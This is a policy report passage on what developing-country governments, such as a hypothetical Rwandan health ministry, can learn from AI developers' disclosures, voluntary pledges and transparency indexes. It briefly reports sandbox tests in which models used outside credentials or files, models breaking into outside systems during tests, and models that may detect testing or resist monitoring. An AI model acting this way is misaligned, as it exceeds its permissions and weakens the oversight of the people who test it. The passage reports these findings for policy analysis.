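| Did anyone outside Anthropic test the model before release? | Answered | The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design did. |
| Which questions will the safeguards block? | Partly answered | They block most biology research tasks. The rate for ordinary clinical questions is missing. |
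| If the model can reach patient records, will it stay within its permissions? | Partly answered | In a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. A clinic's system is a different setting. |
| Will the ministry hear before the safeguards change? | Partly answered | Anthropic describes changes when it releases a new version. It gives no promise of advance notice. |
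| How much Kinyarwanda was in the training data? | Unanswered | Anthropic does not publish the dataset or its make-up. |
| How often would the model miss an emergency described in Kinyarwanda? | Unanswered | Probably nobody has run this test. |
| Do patients do better when nurses use it? | Unanswered | Only a trial in clinics could show this. |
| Who is responsible for a wrong referral? | Unanswered | This depends on the contract and on Rwandan law. |

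The two full answers concern the price and the names of the testers, and neither shows whether the model is any good at triage. The questions most specific to the clinics are all unanswered. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra would probably leave the ministry without much the same information, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for its developer to test each one in each language.

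Even the partial answer about blocked questions means the ministry would need to test two models. According to Help Net Security, when Fable blocks a biology request, Anthropic has an older model, Opus 5, answer it instead. A nurse describing a suspected haemorrhagic fever might trigger the filter by mistake, and Opus 5 would then be giving advice in a case where an error could spread disease.

The sandbox figure improved greatly within ten weeks, falling from 21% to 3.1%, so a test of the September version is little help in judging November's. The ministry will also need to repeat any test it runs with each new version.

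### Secrets, missing tests and missing staff

Anthropic has not published the Kinyarwanda share of the dataset, which it knows or could work out. If a rule forced the company to publish that figure, the ministry still would not learn how often the model misses emergencies in Kinyarwanda, because nobody has tested for this.

In health care, information is lacking mostly because too few tests have been done, not because of secrecy at Anthropic or OpenAI. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. It also finds that few AI health interventions have been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use, and that evidence relevant to low- and middle-income countries is particularly scarce.

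The ministry could run a first test itself. It could collect past cases with known outcomes, have nurses write up the symptoms in Kinyarwanda, and compare the model's suggestions with those of experienced doctors. The number of emergencies in the sample matters most. If the model catches all *n* emergencies, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). So a model that catches all 30 emergencies in a sample could still miss one in ten, and the ministry would need a perfect score on about 300 to lower that limit to one in a hundred.

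If one case in ten is an emergency, the ministry needs 3,000 cases. At 3.6 cents each, running them through Fable would cost about $108. Nurses' and doctors' time to prepare and judge the cases would be more expensive, and the country is considering AI triage partly because it has too few nurses and doctors. Doctors could reuse their judgements for the next version of the model, but somebody would still have to rerun the test and examine the errors.

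Staff shortages also limit the use of information that is already public. Anthropic's August risk report runs to 186 pages, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found almost all of it meaningfully new, including alarming details that the company did not have to disclose. A ministry with one overworked technology adviser may never read it. The World Bank found that governments of developing countries cite skills and connectivity as main obstacles to using AI in front-line public services, and data as the main obstacle in back-office work.

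The World Bank reports that high-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams. These teams detect and contain attacks, and a government would want them to read any warning about a new model's hacking ability. Only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the main international association in the field. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts teams and the second counts countries with a team in FIRST.

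The larger figure counts teams and the smaller one counts countries, so comparing them does not establish that rich countries have more than 80 times as many teams. A single rich country can host dozens, at banks and universities as well as in government. The World Bank also took the comparison from a paper it published in 2024. A country can have a working team that has not joined FIRST. Still, six is a small share of the roughly two dozen countries the World Bank classes as low-income, and most of the rest probably lack a team with strong international contacts.

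There has been some progress: the World Bank (2025) reports that it helped 64 countries build basic cyber defences between 2014 and 2024. In Ghana, it helped set up a national response team and a cybersecurity authority, and people have used the resulting contact point for reporting cybercrime more than 50,000 times. In June 2026, the World Bank (2026) also listed national teams in Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Kyrgyz Republic and Sierra Leone among its results. A team that can handle a ransomware attack may be unable to evaluate a frontier model, but it can act on a warning from someone who has evaluated it.

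Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made a similar point in November 2026. He told Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that countries' capacity to assess and manage AI risks "remains deeply uneven". Gill wanted governments to work out what kind of national evaluation capacity they need and make the case for funding it. He also said that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without understanding the local context, not only at the frontier. The hypothetical clinics in Rwanda would face that problem even with a much weaker model.

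### What leading governments do not know either

The US and British governments do not have complete information either, partly because some of it does not exist. Anthropic said in its August report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", Axios reported. If a developer's best tests have stopped measuring progress, even a government that receives every result cannot tell how much more capable the next model is.

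Testing is harder when a model suspects it is being tested, even for testers with the best access. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts can also disagree when they have similar evidence. Anthropic decided that its use of AI in research had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomy, but Mowshowitz argues that METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up rules out confidence in that decision.

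Leading governments also depend on what developers know about themselves. Anthropic could not have told any government that its filters were off before it noticed the fault itself. After finding it, Anthropic said it was now more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about, according to The Next Web. No other developer has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which could mean that the others have no such faults, have not looked for them, or have not disclosed them.

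Developing governments are at a particular disadvantage because they also lack much of what others have already found out. The US government can examine some unreleased models without their safeguards, and Britain usually can too, while the public reads a summary. Rich countries have more specialists who can fix the problems a warning identifies. A hospital in Ohio that wants to try AI triage in English can draw on more research than one in Kigali, although very little of that research measures what happened to patients.

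## What companies publish by choice

Since 2023, frontier developers have signed several pledges to publish some of the information that governments lack. The pledges are not legally binding, so each company decides whether to sign, how to interpret the wording and when it has done enough.

### From pledge to publication

Governments usually announce a pledge, but companies can have a lot of say in what goes into it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that company leaders had drafted the principles they signed at the White House in September 2026 (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

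After signing a voluntary commitment, a company writes and publishes the promised documents itself. These are mostly system cards and a safety framework, the company's policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if it finds them. Governments have rarely assigned anyone to check the documents. Academics and nonprofits such as METR do check them, but they mostly have to rely on what the company chose to publish.

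A company that breaks a voluntary commitment can expect bad publicity and perhaps difficult questions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) cites Google, which was very late in publishing the model card (its name for a system card) and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers asked how the delay fitted with Google's public commitments, but they could not impose a penalty.

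Four developers agreed around the time of the Bletchley summit to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. When Computer Weekly asked whether Britain would make such commitments mandatory, the government replied that the new agreements from Seoul "speak for themselves".

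### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul pledge sets the most detailed duties of the main schemes. The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025. No company from Africa, Latin America or South Asia is on the list.

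Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, a signatory undertakes to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and monitor how close its models come;
- set out how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one, which in the extreme means not developing or releasing the model at all;
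- give named roles and enough resources to the people responsible for all this;
- publish how it is carrying out these duties, with the exceptions for risk and commercial secrets;
- explain what part governments, academics and the public play in assessing its risks, if any.

By the Paris summit of February 2025, each company had to publish a safety framework covering these points. A company may change its approach later if it publishes the change and its reasons. So Anthropic did not break the pledge merely by rewording its weapons threshold.

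Signatories also accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is harder to reconcile with practice. Mowshowitz complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether its second biological threshold had been breached. But the pledge doesn't specify who must be able to make the assessment, and Anthropic could reply that its own staff can.

Developing countries do not appear in the Seoul text, so their governments can count only on the public version.

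### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, under its Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Participating companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, test and secure their systems, handle incidents and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

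A common questionnaire makes it easier for an official to compare companies. However, the companies describe themselves, mostly in general terms, and a ministry choosing between two models would learn little about either. The closest the questionnaire comes to developing countries is a question about support for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Of these schemes, only the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which companies made at the New Delhi summit, are aimed directly at developing countries. The signatories included Indian developers as well as global frontier companies. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket among the Indian signatories.

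The companies made two commitments. The first is to analyse how people use their systems and publish the findings in anonymised, aggregated form, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's IT ministry wants this evidence to support policy on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The second is to test their systems more across languages and cultural settings.

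The value of the usage data to a particular government depends on how finely companies break down the figures. A developer might have too few users in a small country to publish detailed figures without identifying someone.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the commitment on multilingual evaluation clear but nonbinding, and credits it to years of research and advocacy. The commitment addresses the kind of gap in testing that the Kinyarwanda triage example revealed. But a company could probably meet it by testing in Hindi and Swahili but not Kinyarwanda, and a general test of language ability would not measure how often a model misses an emergency.

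Developers have their own reason to test in more languages. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published guidance on multilingual tests for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The guidance, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, warns that English-only tests may understate what a model can do, because some of the relevant knowledge exists mainly in other languages. A result like the British institute's, where a model actually broke in, is still valid, but a finding of no danger is less reassuring elsewhere if the testers used only English.

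This overlap of interests has limits. For weapons risks, the languages that matter most are probably those with a large technical literature, such as Russian and Chinese. Developers may therefore extend their safety tests to many languages before they reach the ones that patients in Kigali or Phnom Penh speak.

### Washington, September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them. Each company accepted four layers of control over its frontier models:

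1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
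4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The third layer is new among these schemes, because the Seoul companies promised only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". However, PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that the pact's signatories have no duty to publish what the auditors find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that they need not use a common auditor or testing method. They agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

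The Washington accord aims to give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology, according to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. A foreign ministry that buys from one of these companies is a customer, but it will know only that an audit took place unless the company chooses to share the report. The ministry also gets documents under the Seoul commitments, but nobody is required to verify them.

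Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that the companies would police each other because their businesses were at stake. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that he also suggested on the day of the accord that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement and quoted Zuckerberg calling the plan "a start".

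Trump's argument about business incentives has some merit. A company whose model hacks a customer will probably lose that customer. But the incentive is much weaker when only the auditor and the board know about a fault. The accord leaves room for Congress to turn its steps into law later, although Trump opposes new federal AI legislation for now.

### Whether companies kept their earlier promises

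The best study of compliance examines an older American scheme, so its results are mainly of historical interest. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House on testing, information sharing, security, public reporting and research on risks. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

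Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the pledge's own words. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done what each indicator described. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of them scored zero.

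The study shows that, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, the public could confirm only about half of what they had promised. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the rest. The companies did not necessarily break those other promises. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have excellent security and still score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. Some of the 16 companies also hardly train models of their own.

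The Seoul promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has a safety framework on its website. About a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 11 companies, though xAI's was a draft and OpenAI's was marked as a beta version. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, Nvidia had also published one, bringing the count to 12, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The promise had 20 signatories.

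All three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, were among the eight without a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed. These gaps matter to governments considering open-weight Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones, because they can download a model but may find no account of which dangers its developer tested for.

METR's count also shows only that frameworks exist. A framework can still be vague, or set thresholds so high that no model will reach them soon.

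### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader than the White House study because it scores companies on what would be useful to know, whether or not they promised to publish it. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the index. It shares two authors with the White House study, so the two are not fully independent views of the industry.

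*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then object to their draft scores or supply more information, and this process raised the average score by almost ten points.

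The table gives the results for all 13 companies. Each of the last three columns gives the share of points a company earned on a group of five indicators that matter particularly to developing governments. "Training data" here means the properties of the data, including its size and mix of languages.

| Company | Score out of 100 | Change since 2024 | Risks | Usage data | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
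| IBM | 95 | Rose | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | Rose | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | 0% | 0% | 20% |
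| Mistral | 18 | −37 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | New | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. A good part of the drop comes from changes in the index. The researchers added four companies that scored very low, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. The researchers also made several tests stricter, and only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

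The training data column is directly relevant to Rwanda's question about Kinyarwanda. Eight companies earned none of the five points, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned one each, for disclosing the size of their datasets. So only IBM, and possibly Writer, could have disclosed which languages their models were trained on.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can publish nearly all of this and stay in business. But IBM told the researchers that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier system. By outside estimates, the developers of the models that took the most computing power disclose the least about how much they used. A ministry that values documentation above ability might reasonably choose a model like Granite, but it can learn much less from IBM's record about what a frontier developer would be willing to publish.

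The rankings also depend heavily on what the scorer counts. IBM leads the index, yet METR found that it had summarised its existing practices instead of publishing a safety framework. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments with 83% but scored 35 out of 100 on the index. The two scores cover different periods, but they are compatible because OpenAI had promised the White House very little about training data or computing power. It could keep those promises well and still leave most questions unanswered.

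The scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and are now well out of date in places. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report more than a year later and would probably score better on risks today. Its score on training data is less likely to have changed, because it still does not publish that data. The researchers also warn that their US-based team may have missed some Chinese practices, such as ways of reporting to the Chinese government, although a Chinese speaker did an extra search.

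The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index that judges companies' conduct as well as their disclosures. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba each got a D or D−. Letter grades from a panel are more subjective than 100 yes-or-no indicators, but a panel can mark a company down for having a bad framework, not just for lacking one.

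### What voluntary reporting has achieved

Developers have told outsiders much more about frontier models than the law required in 2023. The first safety frameworks appeared in September 2023, and within about two years a dozen companies had one. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published tests of what their models could do.

Companies disclosed less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies publish capability results partly because they help sales, while risk results could help someone sue. These motives have little to do with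 the information a health ministry needs.

Some companies have reported their own failures when no pledge clearly required it. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it was missing bioweapon filters, a fault nobody outside the company could have found. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed that their models got into outside systems during tests. These reports can make the companies look worse than competitors that stay silent.

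Outside researchers have sometimes obtained new information by asking for it. When the index team first asked companies to fill in reports, in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. On security, the White House study had found nothing public from 11 of 16 companies about how they protect model weights, but 8 of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed their measures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Wan and colleagues attribute at least part of the improvement to the index.

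A group of developing governments could copy this by agreeing on twenty questions, such as which languages a developer tested its models in and how it tells customers about changes to safeguards, and publishing the answers and refusals side by side. This would cost very little, and none of the governments would need to be able to test a frontier model.

Governments that send questionnaires to AI companies shouldn't count on every company answering. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% (seven of 23) did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so the researchers compiled its report from public sources. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said this sort of transparency did not suit a business selling to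 other businesses. A questionnaire from Lesotho and Belize might get fewer responses than a Stanford team with a well-known ranking, although one from India and Brazil could do better.

AI can at least help with the reading. For the six companies that did not submit reports, the index team had an agent built on Claude 4 search the public record alongside its own researchers. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material on eight. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked convincing, so an expert still had to check its work. Current models are much stronger than Claude 4, and a ministry with one technology adviser could probably now get a usable digest of a 186-page risk report in an afternoon. The adviser would still need to know enough to notice errors in the digest, and AI cannot find documents that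 a company never published.

### "Generic voluntary promises"

Critics think that pledges like these mostly help the industry. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, dismissed the New Delhi summit declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises". Free Malaysia Today also quotes her argument that the declaration's broad support showed the industry approved of the agenda, since the United States signed in New Delhi after refusing to sign in Paris.

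Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more positive about the same declaration. He called its commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all". He wanted countries to build on them and make them legally binding.

Kak and Russell were talking about what governments had signed, but their disagreement also applies to the companies' pledges. "Generic" fits much of the 2023 White House text, which Wang and colleagues criticise as too vague for anyone to tell what would count as keeping it. But the word is unfair to the Seoul pledge, which set a deadline and named a document, so METR could work out that eight companies had not delivered.

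The British lawmakers' criticism of Google's lateness is also the best evidence for Russell's view, since they could make it only because Google had promised something. A specific promise gives outsiders a standard that they can apply even without the power to punish, and a government can apply it at no cost. The same evidence counts against pledges that nobody can check, because they let a company look responsible without changing what it does.

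Some of the binding law that Russell hoped for already exists. California and the European Union have passed laws that require transparency about the risks of frontier AI. Companies had been using safety frameworks for some time before California's law took effect, but it is unclear how much the pledges contributed to these laws. California is home to several of the companies and the EU is one of their largest markets, and few developing governments have either advantage.

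## Why voluntary disclosure stays incomplete

In theory, companies can end up telling buyers everything even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed how. If buyers treat silence as bad news, every seller except the worst gains by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling because sellers leave the silent group one after another, starting with the best.

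In Grossman's example, a seller offers apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may be vague but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The same reasoning holds with only one seller, so the small number of frontier developers does not by itself explain their silence.

### The argument in numbers

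Suppose the quality of AI products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Each developer knows its own product's quality and can either prove it for free or say nothing. If a developer says nothing, buyers expect its product to be of average quality among those whose developers also said nothing.

If no developer discloses, that average is 50, so every developer above 50 gains by disclosing. The remaining silent developers average 25, so those above 25 disclose too. The process can't stop at any threshold *T* above zero, because silence would then be worth *T*/2 and a developer just below *T* could get nearly twice that by disclosing. So every developer discloses, except perhaps one at exactly zero, which has nothing to gain or lose.

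Now suppose that disclosure costs 10. A developer of quality *q* gets *q* − 10 if it discloses and *T*/2 if it stays silent. At the threshold, *q* = *T* and the two payoffs are equal, so *T* − 10 = *T*/2 and *T* = 20. Developers below 20 stay silent, and buyers pay them 10. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* derives the general version from models that Jovanovic and Verrecchia published in the early 1980s. If the cost reaches 50, nobody discloses, because even a perfect product would net only 50, the same as it earns when everyone is silent.

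Finally, suppose disclosure is free again, but half the buyers assume a silent developer's product is worth the average, 50. The other half correctly infer that it is worth *T*/2 on average. A silent developer therefore gets 25 + *T*/4 on average. Setting this equal to *T* gives *T* = 100/3, so developers below about 33 stay silent. Their products are worth about 17 on average, but the trusting buyers pay 50 for them.

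### Claims that buyers cannot check

Grossman assumes that someone independent can check the seller's statement after the sale at almost no cost, as a jeweller can weigh a diamond. He contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. Anthropic's price per token is as easy to check as the diamond's weight. Its statement that a model is below a biological risk threshold is closer to the doctor's claim, because outsiders don't know what result would have crossed the threshold.

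Milgrom points out that his model makes an even stronger assumption, that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A ministry can't verify that statement from a frontier developer, which may have run hundreds of internal tests that no outsider has heard of.

Readers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the seller's facts, and the seller shows the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has ten equally relevant test results and an official has time for three. The official will see the best three and can infer only that the other seven are no better than the worst of these. A developer can therefore include bad news in a long risk report but leave it out of the announcement that most officials read.

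Grossman's remedy for claims that are hard to check is a warranty against failures that are easy to see. A carmaker can't easily prove that it built a car well, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. The remedy assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the product. A missed emergency in a Rwandan clinic could also result from what the nurse typed, so a developer would be reluctant to guarantee against one. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, note that warranties for hospital care are almost unheard of.

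### Tests that nobody ran

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. In his model, some managers lack the information and cannot prove that they lack it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

The worked example shows how much cover this gives. Out of 100 developers, suppose that 20 have never tested their product and the other 80 know its quality. Buyers can't tell which is which, and disclosure is free. The untested products average 50. If tested developers below *T* stay silent, there are 0.8*T* of them, averaging *T*/2. At the threshold, *T* must equal the average of everyone who is silent:

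*T* = (20 × 50 + 0.8*T* × *T*/2) / (20 + 0.8*T*)

The solution is about 31. So if only a fifth of developers have no results, nearly a third of the rest can benefit from hiding theirs, even though every buyer reasons perfectly.

This fits frontier AI well. Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2, and probably nobody has tested any frontier model on triage in Kinyarwanda. The problem may be worse in practice than in the theoretical model, where luck determines who has information, because a developer that expects a bad result can decide not to run the test.

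### Buyers who misread silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment using a simple disclosure game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act on what they were told. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, and senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average. Senders who expected receivers to be more credulous had more reason to hide bad news.

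Receivers in the laboratory made these mistakes when they did not get repeated feedback. Governments are in a similar position, since a ministry may choose an AI system once every few years and never learn what the developer left out. But procurement officials have more time than laboratory players and can take advice, so they may do better.

An article on VoxEU, an economic policy website, recommends helping customers "understand the sound of silence". A ministry could do this by recording every unanswered question as a bad answer. This would sometimes be unfair, because in the example with untested products silence is worth 31, not zero. Still, if all buyers did it, every developer with a result above zero would want to publish. A ministry can go further by buying only from developers that answer.

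### Quality that buyers do not pay for

The basic argument also treats quality as a single scale on which buyers will pay for any improvement. A frontier model has useful abilities and dangerous ones, and some are both. Smith describes a disclosure model by Wagenhofer in which good news can provoke someone else to act against a company, so the company may disclose only moderately good news. A developer whose AI model is exceptionally good at hacking faces this problem, because disclosing that ability may impress customers but also lead Washington to restrict exports.

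Many customers also have no reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to terrorists. A developer can therefore stay silent about biological risk without losing their business, even if the silence makes them suspicious.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies disclosure theory to AI markets and predicts selective reporting. Suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and say less about safety risks or a model's performance in unfamiliar settings. To reflect this, the paper's experiment compared full disclosure with labels that were only partly informative. The paper also cites food labelling, where sellers of healthier products tend to volunteer nutritional information but sellers of less healthy ones often don't.

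Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society, and that governments should subsidise sales made without disclosure. In the example with a cost of 10, the average price is 50 whether or not anyone discloses, but four-fifths of developers pay 10 to prove their quality. That spending only moves money from worse developers to better ones. Jovanovic warned that the result seems to depend on companies being unable to misrepresent their products, an assumption that fits poorly when nobody can check their claims. The result also concerns only sellers and buyers, and a government whose networks are attacked with a frontier model may never have bought anything from the developer.

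### Why a small market adds little pressure

The cost of a disclosure is mostly fixed, while the benefit grows with the number of customers it persuades. Suppose a market is a fifth the size of the one in the example. Proving quality still costs 10, but each point of quality earns only a fifth as much, so the cost is equivalent to 50 in the original market and nobody discloses. Dranove and Jin make the same point about local services, where gathering and spreading information may cost too much for the size of the audience.

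A small country benefits from reports that developers publish for larger markets. Rwanda can read for free a sandbox result that Anthropic publishes for American customers. The lack of pressure matters most for information that only a small market needs, such as the triage test in Kinyarwanda. At 3.6 cents per consultation, a pilot programme of 100,000 consultations would bring Anthropic $3,600. One consultation a year for each of Rwanda's 14 million people would bring in about $500,000. That might pay for one careful test, but Anthropic would need to repeat it for new versions and would face similar requests for many other languages and uses.

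Dranove and Jin also describe suppliers, such as some teaching hospitals, that are already at capacity and gain nothing from publishing good results. Likewise, a developer short of chips would have little reason to try to attract another small customer.

Governments that are not customers put the least pressure on developers to disclose. Unravelling works through prices, so a developer loses no money however suspicious Belize's cybersecurity agency is about a model's hacking ability. Governments that buy together would have more influence over reliability and language tests, but they would probably need law or diplomacy to learn about dangers to people who aren't customers.

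### Help for attackers

Developers also have reasons for secrecy that don't depend on buyers' mistakes. The most serious is that a safety report can help someone cause harm. For example, readers could use a description of how testers got past a bioweapon filter to get past it themselves. The developer may need weeks to fix the fault, and publication can't be undone.

This justifies withholding some details from the public, but not whole reports. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment methods, which train a model to behave well, and specific safeguards such as classifiers or internal monitoring. Describing the methods usually doesn't expose a weakness, but describing the safeguards might. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that developers should disclose how they designed a test, who wrote it and whether its questions had leaked into training data, but need not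 publish questions still in use.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues from experience in computer security that coordinated disclosure can keep AI systems safe and that hiding flaws will not. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a mathematical model of how to release AI models, gives a reason hiding flaws may work even less well in future. As AI makes searching for software flaws nearly free, attackers find them whether or not anyone has disclosed them. The defender then has a head start only while it has the newest model and the attacker has the previous one.

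The model concerns the release of AI models rather than reports, but it supports giving defenders information early. Developing governments usually don't get that head start, since they get new models at the same time as the public, including attackers.

The danger of misuse rarely justifies withholding a finding from a government that has shown it can protect confidential information and has a defensive use for the finding. A national response team needs to know that a model can break into a certain kind of system, and how urgently to act, but usually doesn't need the working attack. A developer can reasonably refuse a government that can't keep the information secure or might use it to attack others, but should have to explain that judgement, because developers can also use risk as a convenient excuse not to share.

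### Trade secrets

Much of what frontier developers learn is expensive to discover but easy to copy. If a company published how it filters its data or rewards good reasoning, rivals could use the method without paying for the failed experiments behind it. Fewer companies might then pay for such research.

Smith's account of competition helps explain which facts companies hide. A company gains from revealing good news that discourages its rivals, such as a lead on a hard benchmark, but loses from revealing good news that rivals can use. This is probably part of why developers publish long lists of capability scores but say almost nothing about training data.

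The argument justifies keeping detailed training methods from the public, and usually from governments too. A health ministry doesn't need to know how to build a competitor to Claude, and a government that wants a national AI industry, as India's does, might pass such methods on. Investigators looking into the misuse of national data would be an exception, because they might need to examine the dataset in confidence.

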